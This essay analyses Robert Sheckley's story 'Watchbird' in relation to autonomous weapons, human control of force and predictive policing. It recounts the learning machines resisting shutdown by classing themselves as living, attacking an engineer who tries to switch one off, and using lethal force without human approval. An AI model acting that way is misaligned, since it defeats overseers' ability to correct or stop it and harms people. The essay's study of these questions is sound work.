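# Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" in debates on autonomous weapons and predictive policing

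## What happens in "Watchbird"

"Watchbird" is a short story by the American writer Robert Sheckley about flying machines that stop murders before they happen. It first appeared in February 1953 in *Galaxy Science Fiction*, a magazine known for satire. Sheckley was twenty-four and had published his first story nine months earlier. His magazine fiction of the 1950s, much of it for *Galaxy*, remains his best-known work, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Sheckley, Robert*. Project Gutenberg offers the full text as a free ebook, *Watchbird* (2009). At least one blog dates the story to 1990, probably because Pulphouse Publishing issued it as a chapbook that year.

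Since armed drones became common, a small number of reviewers, columnists and bloggers have read the story as a forecast of either weapons that choose their own targets or policing that acts before a crime. A remotely piloted drone is an unmanned aircraft whose weapons a human operator fires from a distance, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved in it, so that police can act first.

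### How a watchbird works

The two main characters are Charlie Gelsen, who runs one of the seven companies that make watchbirds, and Macintyre, his chief engineer. At the start, a government representative tells the manufacturers that the President, with the consent of Congress, wants a watchbird division for every city and town in the country. Each company gets a monopoly in one of seven areas.

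The only explanation of the science comes from a police captain, who tells his men what he can remember from the Sunday supplements. He says scientists studied murderers and found that a person about to kill gives off an unusual brain wave, and that the glands also act strangely. The scientists built a machine to detect these signs, but it was too big to move. They tried smaller units in a few police stations, but the warnings came too late for anyone to reach the scene, so they put the detector in a flying machine.

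A watchbird patrols a town in a long curve. When it picks up a faint signal, it compares the signal with the chemical and electrical patterns in its memory. If they match, it spirals down towards the source and knocks the would-be killer over with an electric shock. The first person it shocks is Dinelli, a small-time thief who has panicked and is about to shoot a grocer. His shot hits a display of breakfast food instead. The watchbird then returns to its patrol, stores any new facts it has learned about murder, and immediately exchanges them for those of all the other watchbirds, without any person checking the information.

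Gelsen objects to only one feature of the watchbirds, the learning circuits that let them revise what counts as murder. The circuits exist because some murderers show no telltale brain wave or glandular change, and without learning the machines could stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. When Gelsen warns against letting a machine make decisions that belong to people, the representative cites Gelsen's own testimony that watchbirds would not be fully efficient without the circuits. The representative adds that holding the machines back on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the innocent people killed each year, and Gelsen unhappily agrees.

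Later, to reassure him, Macintyre recites what the engineers have built into the circuits. There are five conditions:

1. The purpose of a watchbird is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of one living organism by another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
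4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. Data that fit condition 2 can reveal these.

Macintyre, who asks Gelsen whether he realises how foolproof the system is, assigns the first three conditions to the routine functions and the last two to the learning circuits. The last two also change the effect of condition 2, the definition of murder. As long as a watchbird relies on brain waves and glands, a loose definition does little harm, because the sensor picks out only people who show the signs the scientists found. Condition 5 makes the watchbird look beyond the sensor's readings for murderers whose conduct fits the definition, so the wording of condition 2 then determines who gets a shock.

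### The definition of murder, and how it widens

Gary Pullman (2020), in *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks*, a post on a blog about writing horror fiction, compares this definition with a more traditional one: "the unlawful premeditated killing of one human being by another." He finds the engineers' wording odd, since killers seldom break or mangle anybody, and too broad, since it covers any living organism and not only human beings. (His traditional version is more like a dictionary definition than a statutory one. American legal definitions usually refer to malice aforethought, and premeditation mostly separates first-degree murder from second-degree.) Pullman's main point holds and can be extended. Condition 2 also omits "unlawful" and any reference to the killer's intent, and it includes maltreatment, so nobody has to die. Sheckley bases an incident on nearly every one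 of these gaps.

At first, the learning circuits work as their designers intended. Roger Greco is a hired killer who feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signal. A watchbird identifies him anyway by extrapolating from the shared data, and knocks him down with a shock as he takes aim. He gets up and aims again, and a second shock floors him. A third kills him as he tries to aim from the ground. His intended victim walks to his car without noticing. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again.

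The first sign of trouble comes when a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen guesses at once that the machines now treat killing animals as murder. He tells the packers to mechanise their slaughtering and goes back to his paperwork. Then a watchbird gets into a prison and stops an execution, striking down the warden and the guards. One guard shouts that this isn't murder. He is legally right, but condition 2 makes no exception for lawful killing. Watchbirds also shock a farmer for raising a whip to his horse and a hunter for aiming at a deer. Soon fishermen are calling Gelsen, and one says his family is starving.

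All these people fall within the definition as Macintyre recited it, so a better-drafted condition 2 might have spared them. The later errors occur because nobody defined "living organism" for the watchbirds, and their learning circuits develop their own definition. A watchbird shocks an old man who is stalking a fly with a rolled newspaper; the shock is mild, but his heart is weak and he dies. The watchbirds come to count themselves as living organisms, and then other machines too, since a car is made of metal and runs. A driver who has pulled over for a nap cannot turn off his ignition, and switching off a radio becomes dangerous. Eventually the watchbirds count the Earth itself as alive, so farmers may not plough it. Farmers may not harvest either, because grain and potatoes are alive.

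When a surgeon is about to operate, a watchbird detects only a knife about to cut into a body, so it drives the surgeon away and stands guard while the patient dies. The watchbirds don't count that death as murder, or the famine that follows the lost harvests, because, as Sheckley explains, they respond to acts but not to omissions. They also police animals and plants, killing wolves that hunt rabbits and rabbits that eat vegetables. By now their shocks are lethal, because murders had risen by their own count and they concluded that milder methods had failed. The police captain reports that homicide in the ordinary sense has risen too, by fifty per cent, because the watchbirds are too busy with cars and spiders. The story does not mention that if a watchbird is a living organism, then a watchbird that electrocutes a rabbit has committed murder under condition 2.

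Sheckley makes clear that the watchbirds are not conscious, although Pullman describes them as conscious. Macintyre says they have no more consciousness than a thermometer, and the narrator later confirms that they have none. They keep applying a rule whose terms nobody defined precisely, and when one watchbird extends a term, the change spreads to all the others.

Macintyre thinks the problem is that everyone assumed the watchbirds would think as people do. He says the engineers should have qualified the conditions, and that they need only tell the machines that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen doubts it. To qualify the conditions properly, he says, they would have to know what murder is and why, "and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the watchbirds." This goes too far, since people could know exactly what murder is and still want help preventing it. But Macintyre's fix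 is harder than it sounds. Writing "human being" into condition 2 would have protected the slaughterhouse worker and the fisherman. Protecting the executioner would require a machine that could apply the law, and protecting the surgeon would require one that could recognize the purpose of a cut.

Jesse Willis, of the audio-fiction site SFFaudio, puts this quarrel over words at the centre of the story. He thinks the technology is "nothing like plausible" and was never the issue, and that Sheckley is really asking how a killing differs from a murder. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance is less sure that Sheckley has a position at all. He or she treats the plot as a comedy of errors and notes that the same machines save a man from the electric chair and let a patient die on the operating table, so a reader can't tell even whether Sheckley opposed the death penalty. The two readings are compatible,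 because a story can show that a definition fails without supplying a better one, as "Watchbird" does.

### The shutdown and the Hawks

Washington orders a temporary shutdown while Gelsen is still taking calls from fishermen. The watchbirds have no central control, so engineers can only turn them off one by one, when the machines return to the factory for their weekly repair check. A rival company, Monroe, turns off about a quarter of its watchbirds this way. Then a watchbird in Gelsen's repair room knocks out the senior control engineer as he tries to switch it off.

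Gelsen infers that when the Monroe watchbirds were shut down, the others compared the data and classed themselves as living. Condition 2 forbids stopping the functions of a living organism, and turning off a watchbird stops its functions. The watchbirds still carry an order to return for repair, but the order to preserve life is stronger, so they stay in the air.

Macintyre estimates that without repairs the watchbirds will wear out in six months to a year, but the country cannot wait that long for food. He mentions that in Australia a germ that attacked only rabbits had almost wiped them out, and Gelsen tells him to work on that idea and bring in the other companies' engineers. They build the Hawk, a faster and better-armoured flying machine that hunts watchbirds.

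Although Gelsen has a hand in starting the Hawks, he argues against the plan when the manufacturers meet to approve it. He wants to let the watchbirds run down on their own, and to use machines in future "but not as judges and teachers and fathers." The representative answers that refusing to cooperate will be treason. Sheckley makes Gelsen a conflicted hero. A little earlier Gelsen had asked what people would eat in six months, and he leaves the meeting wondering whether he knew what he meant.

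The Hawks go into production within days. They have learning circuits specialised for hunting, but the engineers leave out any restricting circuits to get them into the air quickly and reject remote control as too slow. The watchbirds adapt, since each one that falls transmits something to the rest, and the Hawks' daily kill drops from seventy-two to fifty. Macintyre is confident it will recover. Gelsen asks him what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and suggests designing something to hunt the Hawks. The story ends with a Hawk closing in on a watchbird, having just discovered that there are other types of living organism, "Which had to be murdered."

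The story ends there. In Pullman's account, the Hawks destroy most of the watchbirds, turn on people, and give way to ever better machines until humanity is extinct. That is a fair guess about where things are heading, but none of it happens in the story, and its final sentence does not single out human beings.

### Radio and television versions

ABC broadcast a radio version of the story on 19 February 1953, the month it was published, in a short-lived series sponsored by *Galaxy* (Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Tales of Tomorrow*). Other radio versions followed in South Africa in 1968 (OTRR episode log, *SF 68*) and in the United States in 2000. A television version was part of a 2007 anthology series, which ABC cancelled after four of its six episodes, so "Watchbird" was first shown in Canada later that year (Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Masters of Science Fiction*).

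Readers who look further will probably find Tangent Online's *Watchbird*, a short review of the 1953 broadcast that gets several things wrong. It lists the play as the first episode of its series, on 1 January, but the log in OTRR's *Tales of Tomorrow* puts it eighth. It also sets the story in 2003, a year that may come from the radio script. The printed text gives no date, and its world has radio tubes and horse-drawn wagons.

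Tangent also lists television versions in *The Twilight Zone* and *Babylon 5*, but neither appears in SFFaudio's list of adaptations. The most likely explanation is a misread credit, because the synopsis in FilmAffinity's *Masters of Science Fiction* attributes the 2007 teleplay to J. Michael Straczynski and lists those two series in brackets after his name as earlier work. That credit is itself out of date. In *JMS*, a 2006 mailing-list thread by Jan and jmsatb5, Straczynski, posting as jmsatb5, explained that he had removed his name after extensive revisions and that the script was now Sam Egan's. The watchbirds never belong to an army in the printed story, but in the television version they are first used as military weapons, and in Tangent's summary of the radio play the military builds them.

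## Armed drones and the decision to use force

Michael R. Neno (2019), reviewing the 2007 television series for Film Review Central, explains that the hero of its "Watchbird" episode, Charlie Kramer, designs the watchbirds as unmanned military drones that can detect murderous intent. His boss and the government then force him to allow their use in American cities to deter crime. Neno thought "Watchbird" might be the most topical of the six episodes. Robert Bell (2008), writing in the Canadian magazine *Exclaim!*, found the episode shallow and talky, and noted that these watchbirds kill people for their intentions rather than their actions.

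The scriptwriters invented the transfer from battlefield to city, but it is realistic. Elizabeth Joh's *UCLA Law Review* article *Policing Police Robots* (2016) describes the 1033 Program, a federal scheme that has passed surplus mine-resistant vehicles and grenade launchers to local police departments. Joh expects armed robots to reach police the same way.

### What readers saw in the story

Jesse Willis of SFFaudio mentions the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone that carries Hellfire missiles, but he is more interested in why people use such weapons than in the technology. He thinks anyone who seeks to govern should read "Watchbird" as they might read *Animal Farm*. His reading doesn't depend on the machine's autonomy, because whoever orders a Reaper strike also needs a way to tell a killing from a murder.

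Boing Boing made a bolder claim in the headline of a 2013 blog post, *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953*. The post quoted the scene in which Gelsen objects to the learning circuits, and several readers replied that the comparison with drones didn't fit. One wrote that military drones were "simply remote controlled airplanes" and that a human did the actual killing, but wanted a serious discussion before anyone allowed full automation. Another answered that the discussion should happen now, since the United States was already spending $813 million on the X-47B, an experimental unmanned aircraft. A third blamed the policy rather than the weapon, and argued that drone crews can watch a target for longer because they have no pilot to protect.

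The objection about human operators is correct, so the headline does not accurately describe the drones of 2013. One reader defended the comparison by treating the watchbirds as a metaphor for a policy of "constant preemptive threat elimination." That argument is stronger, but a government could pursue such a policy with ordinary bombers.

The Late Enlightenment's *The Law-Giving Machines* (2013), a post on a personal blog, concedes from the start that existing drones are semi-autonomous, but says that watchbirds exist already, "although with less autonomy and more firepower." The blogger expects the remaining autonomy to arrive in small steps. Someone might, for example, add software that applies the laws of war to a strike because permission from a military lawyer takes too long. The post warns of an enforcer that nobody can call back when a rule has effects its makers didn't foresee. It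 also notes the power that the machines give to the people who control them. Gelsen, who never liked slaughtering, changes a whole industry with one instruction when he tells the meat packers to mechanise.

In *Droning On*, a magazine column from July 2022, the novelist Alan Dean Foster (2022) discusses a proposal by Axon, the maker of Tasers, to mount one on a small drone that could fly in through a window and stop an active shooter. A human operator would control it. Foster sees the advantages but wonders what would happen when a suspect was out of the operator's range. He suggests that somebody could program the drone with a description and send it to find and incapacitate the person, and he then refers readers to "Watchbird." Axon had paused the project in June, days after announcing it, and most members of its AI ethics board resigned over the plan.

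### How much a person still decides

The underlying question in these arguments is what a person must do before a machine uses force. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if the machine attacks only after someone approves the particular attack. A human is "on the loop" if the machine attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it in time; the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can work this way. A human is "out of the loop" if people switch the machine on and have no further part in individual attacks. A weapon with only a veto is already an autonomous weapon, because it can attack without anyone's approval.

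The Reaper and Axon's drone both need a person to approve each use of force. So did the robot that Dallas police used in July 2016 to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot and killed five officers. As Joh recounts, the police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and detonated it beside him. It was the first time American police had deliberately used a lethally armed robot, and the robot could not make decisions on its own. Joh also describes the Chinese AnBot, which closely resembles Sheckley's watchbirds. It patrols by itself and carries an electric riot-control tool, but it uses the tool only on a remote operator's command.

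The watchbirds and the Hawks use force without human approval, and nobody can veto it. When a prison guard draws his gun to stop a watchbird, it strikes him before he can fire.

Weapons now in use are harder to classify, because much of the evidence comes from interested parties. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, with humans still in control, though very remotely. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, uses AI to search for and select targets on its own. If so, the V2U is in the same category as the watchbirds, but Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones,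 but not yet on a wide scale.

A person can also be formally in the loop without having much control. Joh points out that an operator who can't tell how a machine reached its recommendation may be unable to judge it. One supervisor watching dozens of robots, each making split-second decisions, would have little more than a veto, "if at all."

### Gelsen's objection and its critics

Gelsen never states his objection very clearly, but it amounts to this:

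1. The decision to use force belongs to people.
2. A learning machine that nobody monitors makes that decision itself.
3. So the manufacturers should not release it.

Gelsen's position is narrower than the first premise. He tells the meeting that he is "one hundred per cent in favor of a machine to stop murder" and objects only to the learning circuits. Yet a watchbird without learning circuits would also shock people without asking anyone. If a person has to make every decision to use force, Gelsen should reject that machine too. His position is more consistent if he wants people to decide what counts as murder and the machine to apply that rule. The Late Enlightenment reads him in roughly this way, as a man who accepts more efficient enforcement but fears that the machines' autonomy will let the moral rules mutate.

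One of the story's three replies comes from a corporation president, who says the watchbird will only reinforce "the decisions made by honest men" since time began. He is denying the second premise, since on his view people made the decision long ago and the machine carries it out. This would be a good answer if the rule stayed fixed, but Macintyre explains that the learning circuits exist to search out new definitions of murder, and people have made no decision about those.

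The government representative appeals to the victims, and Gelsen has no answer. But much of the appeal supports having watchbirds at all, which Gelsen already accepts. He objects to the learning circuits, and watchbirds without them would miss 30 per cent of murders. That is a lot of deaths, but the representative talks as if the choice were between full protection and none.

When Gelsen calls the machines inhuman, the engineer Macintyre replies that this is the best thing about them, because nobody can bribe or drug them. His reply challenges the first premise, since if people can be corrupted, they may not be the right ones to decide when to use force.

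The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (2014) that anyone who values the rule of law should want robots to do as much of the enforcing as possible. For him, the purpose of law is to have everyone live by the same principles, applied impartially. But the people who administer law are biased and weak-willed, they get tired, and they can't work out everything their principles imply. He thinks robots could become "unbiased engines of legal purpose."

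MacIntosh also denies that this would be a great departure. A commander who sends a soldier into battle, or a police chief who sends an officer on patrol, already hands decisions to an agent he doesn't directly control. Law and armies divide moral labour by rank and role, so a robot would need to master only the part of morality that goes with its job. MacIntosh thinks that in the last moment before a weapon kills, making the right decision matters more than who or what makes it.

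MacIntosh qualifies his case in two ways that bear on the watchbirds. He accepts that the state of the technology at a given time limits what people may responsibly delegate, and he ends with second thoughts about whether laws are unambiguous rules that apply without controversy. If they are not, even an impartial machine would be applying someone's interpretation of them, as the watchbirds' trouble with executions and surgery suggests.

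The plot doesn't settle the dispute between Gelsen and MacIntosh, because the watchbirds work from a bad definition. MacIntosh could agree that nobody should have released them and still defend a better machine. To test Gelsen's objection, Sheckley would have needed watchbirds that continued to stop only real murderers. The early weeks come close to this. Violent crime falls to a quarter of its old level, and Gelsen drops his objection for as long as the machines work and is ready to admit that he was wrong. Nobody in the story protests that a watchbird has killed the gunman Roger Greco without a trial. One of the Boing Boing readers thought the case against extrajudicial killing came through more strongly in the radio adaptation than in print.

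Present-day opponents of autonomous weapons make the objection without arguing that the weapons will malfunction. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology." This is Gelsen's first premise in its strong form, and "Watchbird" offers almost no evidence for or against it. Nothing in the plot would change the mind of a reader who shares MacIntosh's view that what matters is making the right decision.

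Hinds also argues that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot be held accountable for an attack. In the story, once the watchbirds go wrong, the president of Monroe announces that the manufacturers do not feel responsible and that the government must accept the blame, "both moral and financial." Gelsen has several dozen lawsuits on his desk, which he is passing on to the government. By the end he tells Macintyre that the fault is his own and everyone's, but blame shared that widely would not help a plaintiff much. A defender of the machines can answer that the law could hold the person who releases a weapon responsible for what it does. That works fairly well when the weapon follows a known rule, but badly when it adopts a new definition after its release, so the watchbirds' learning circuits strengthen Hinds's second argument too.

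### Recall and the Hawks

Sheckley's engineers could switch off the watchbirds at the weekly repair check, although some of the Boing Boing readers complained that the engineers forgot to include an off switch. The shutdown worked only while the watchbirds obeyed the order to come in, and a shutdown that depends on the machine obeying is only as reliable as its other instructions.

MacIntosh describes several situations in which it would be harmful for a weapon to be recallable. A commander may think most clearly before an attack and lose his nerve or his judgement during it. Some threats deter an enemy only if nobody can withdraw them. And if a weapon can be recalled by radio, an enemy may learn to imitate the signal.

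The last point matters for real weapons, but it wouldn't excuse the watchbirds' designers. Their machines constantly exchange data with each other, so the designers had already accepted the risks of an open channel, yet they didn't include a recall command. MacIntosh also says that a commander should reconsider when an attack proves far more deadly than expected, and the fishermen's calls were news of that kind. He would disagree with Gelsen about learning in the field. He says it may be right to test a robot in live battle so that it learns to make better moral decisions, provided the expected benefit is large enough. In the story, the government ran much the same experiment on a whole country, with a week's delay before anyone could reach a given machine.

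Building the Hawks repeats the mistake under time pressure. Sheckley merges the speed needed in the fight with the speed needed to get the weapon into service. Remote control seemed too slow for the fight, and the engineers left out the restricting circuits to save time.

In Joh's modern version of the first argument, waiting for a human to approve or veto a counterattack on a battlefield may waste critical fractions of a second. Recent American statements on anti-drone weapons are mostly about the second kind of speed, how quickly the military can buy and field them. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the Pentagon's counter-drone task force refuses to put up with "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat moves fast. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued in November is meant to reform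 the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). These complaints about procurement would justify buying a weapon sooner, but they give no reason to remove its operator.

In 2025 Ukrainian crews were flying small interceptor drones such as the Sting into Russian attack drones, usually with a pilot steering. Such weapons are the easiest to justify automating, because their targets are uncrewed machines. Gelsen's first premise, if it concerns force against people, hardly applies to them. Sheckley's ending is well chosen because the Hawk also starts as a weapon against machines, and it endangers everything else only when it expands its range of targets. The Late Enlightenment compares this to an autoimmune disease. The comparison fits the Hawk, which has learning circuits,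 but not an interceptor with a fixed list of targets, which could still hit the wrong aircraft but would not start attacking new kinds of targets.

Gelsen expects the race to continue, and tells Macintyre that whatever hunts the Hawks will have to be even more self-sufficient. Joh foresees something similar between countries, where American restraint might give way easily if an enemy used lethal autonomous robots against American soldiers. In "Watchbird", however, the same seven companies build both machines, so Gelsen can at least propose to stop and let the watchbirds wear out. A country whose enemy is building autonomous weapons can't end the race by itself, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty.

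### The law in December 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of armed conflict applies to them, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Governments disagree about whether that is enough. Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons, while most governments at the latest UN talks held that it was never designed for automated targeting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

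Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. Many states support new rules. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for a UN resolution on the subject. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November, a bloc of seven states, including Austria and Brazil, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines.

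The conference ended with a compromise in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at two in the morning the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate," and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but other accounts agree on the result. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate."

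American policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons either. Joh wrote in 2016 that military policy required human involvement in any potentially lethal action, and she quoted a deputy defense secretary's promise not to delegate lethal authority to a machine. The Pentagon's written directive was looser. Both the 2012 version and the January 2023 reissue call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which need not mean that a person approves each attack. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also includes those that an operator can override. The terms remain in dispute. Tan (2026) contends in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update.

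The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work.

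Even a binding protocol would probably not cover the watchbirds of the printed story. The CCW governs weapons in armed conflict, whereas the watchbirds, like Axon's drone and the Dallas robot, do police work in a country at peace. In the United States, constitutional limits on police use of force would apply to them. Joh argued in 2016 that robots also need their own rules on how much force they may use and how closely a person must control it.

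## Machines that act before a crime

The main difference between a watchbird and a police officer is that the watchbird shocks people before they commit murder. Campaigners call this kind of action pre-crime, a word from Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956). Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime*, a British campaign page, uses the word for action against people the authorities believe are at risk of offending, and objects to facial recognition, gang databases and social media mining under the same heading. The word is so broad that it obscures differences that matter for reading Sheckley.

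Police can forecast where crimes will occur and send patrols there, without naming anybody. They can score people by how likely each is to commit a crime in the coming months or years. Or they can detect an attack as it begins, from what someone is doing or feeling at that moment. Predictive policing normally means the first two methods, and *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the British civil liberties group Liberty, covers both. An attacker detected as he begins has almost no time left to change his mind, far less than someone scored on what he might do over the next two years.

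### The robber and the hired killer

The first watchbirds detect attacks. One shocks the thief Dinelli just as he is about to fire at the grocer. A police officer in the shop would have had good grounds to do the same, and the watchbird's advantage is that it can get there in time.

Roger Greco gives off no bodily signs, so a watchbird has to infer his intent. It does this while he is still leaning against a building with his hands in his pockets, but it doesn't shock him until he takes aim. The inference is new, but the machine intervenes about as late as it did with Dinelli, which may be why the scene is so easy to approve of. Sheckley doesn't explain which data gave Greco away, and a man who waits outside a building with a gun in his pocket could also be a bodyguard.

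Later, their learning circuits also lead the watchbirds to intervene sooner. Hunters who think of shooting one down mostly don't try, because the machines quickly sense the intent. By then Sheckley compares the watchbirds to lightning that "anticipated your moves and punished your intentions."

The policemen in the story see a legal problem at once. If the watchbirds prevent crimes, one of them asks, "how'll they be crimes?" Nobody can hang for a murder he hasn't committed. Officer Celtrics asks whether this means no one will arrest the would-be murderer, and the captain admits he doesn't know how the authorities will handle that.

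The law already has an answer for Dinelli and Greco. Most legal systems punish attempts, in England once a person has done something "more than merely preparatory" and in many American states once the person has taken a "substantial step." Dinelli has attempted a robbery, whatever he was about to do with the gun. Greco has attempted a murder by the time he aims, and has presumably conspired with whoever hired him. The policeman's question becomes hard only if the machine acts before any such step. If the watchbird had struck Greco while he was leaning against the wall, a prosecutor would have had a man, a gun and a machine's prediction, and nothing at the scene would have shown whether the prediction was right.

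### Dick, Niven and *Chien 51*

In "The Minority Report", three mutants called precogs foresee crimes, and the police arrest the predicted offenders and hold them in detention camps, although the police chief concedes that in a sense these people are innocent. Then the precogs predict that the chief himself will kill a man he has never met. Because he sees the forecast, he can decide to act differently, and one precog's dissenting report takes this into account.

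Dick's police use something like a person score, but with a named victim and a date. His puzzle depends on the time between forecast and act, since a person who learns of the forecast may prove it wrong, and Dinelli has no time to do so. Dick's system also invites the objection that it imprisons, for years, people who might have chosen otherwise. The early watchbirds avoid this objection because they don't imprison anybody.

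The blog The Late Enlightenment pairs "Watchbird" with Larry Niven's "Cloak of Anarchy" (1972). In Niven's story, floating machines called copseyes watch over parks where people may do anything except attack each other. If a fight is about to start, a copseye stuns both attacker and victim, who wake up later with a hangover. Someone disables the copseyes, and within hours the visitors have formed factions and begun fighting. The blogger suggests a reading in which the machines caused the trouble, because people who cannot hurt one another have no reason to learn restraint, though the more obvious moral is that people need authority to behave.

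People could lose restraint even if a machine never made a mistake, a harm Sheckley barely considers. The late rise in ordinary homicide may be a sign of it, though Celtrics blames the rise on the watchbirds being busy elsewhere. If that were the whole explanation, homicide should have returned to its old level and not gone above it. Lost restraint could account for the difference, but so could the famine or the captain's decision to cut the homicide squad to a skeleton crew.

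An unsigned review on a University of Sydney website, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, compares the story with the French film *Chien 51* (2025), in which the police of a future Paris rely on an AI called ALMA. The reviewer finds Sheckley's tale "much more focussed" on the same theme but doesn't explain why. One reason may be that the film is a thriller about the murder of ALMA's inventor.

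### False alarms

The learning circuits are meant to raise detection from 70 per cent towards 100. The government representative who defends them doesn't mention the people the watchbirds might shock by mistake. When an act is rare, even a very good detector can flag far more people who were not going to commit it than people who were.

In an invented example, 50 people in a population of 1,000,000 are about to kill. A detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It therefore flags about 50 people who are about to kill and about 1,000 who are not, so only about 5 per cent of its flags are correct.

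Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a stricter setting catches 70 per cent of the killers and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It flags 35 killers and 100 other people, so about a quarter of its alarms are real. The looser setting catches about 15 more killers but produces 900 more false alarms, or about 60 for each extra killer.

Better evidence can catch more killers and reduce false alarms at the same time, and the engineers presumably hoped that learning would supply it. But the original sensor misses murderers who show no bodily signs. To catch them, the watchbirds have to rely on weaker evidence or treat more kinds of conduct as suspicious.

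Whether it is acceptable to flag innocent people in order to catch real offenders depends largely on what happens to the people flagged. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, cite an argument that wrongly identifying someone as a future offender probably does less harm than missing a real one. That is plausible if the person flagged gets a visit from a social worker, and perhaps even if they get a mild shock. In the illustrative example, a detector that killed everyone it flagged would kill about 1,000 innocent people to save 50. Sheckley's machines give a mild shock at first and later a lethal one.

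### Feedback loops

The watchbirds move to lethal shocks because of a feedback loop, in which a system's actions change the data it then learns from. When they widen their definition of murder, they count more murders. Their original directives allow them to kill a murderer if all other means fail, and they treat the higher count as proof that those means have failed.

Sheckley points out that the increase is real under the new definitions. The mistake is to compare an earlier total that includes only attacks on people with a later one that also includes swatted flies. A separate count under the original definition would have shown the early fall in violent crime, and the watchbirds would have had no reason to change their methods.

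Research on feedback in real policing has focused on PredPol, American software that forecasts where crime will occur. Its model comes from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in that area for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crimes. To estimate the drug use that police had missed, they combined a synthetic population, built to match the city's demographics, with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white and poor areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same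 rate.

The bias described so far comes only from old records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the locations it had already targeted.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why this can happen. In their simplest model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one for each. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls in the urn, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a visit to each neighbourhood turns up a crime. The probability that the next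 ball added is an A ball is then:

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The officer could learn the true pattern of crime only if the probability depended on λ_A and λ_B alone, but it also depends on how many balls are already there, which reflects where he went before. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get about 52 per cent of the patrols, but in the model its share tends to 100 per cent. If the rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the starting balls, and the officer never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike.

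Crimes that residents report don't depend on where police patrol, so including them weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction. If police visit A 90 per cent of the time, the software should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there, and only 10 per cent of those they discover in B. They tested this on two Oakland neighbourhoods, one of which should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that police had discovered, it sent every patrol there without the correction and close to the right share with it. The method assumes that recorded crime tracks real crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that it doesn't.

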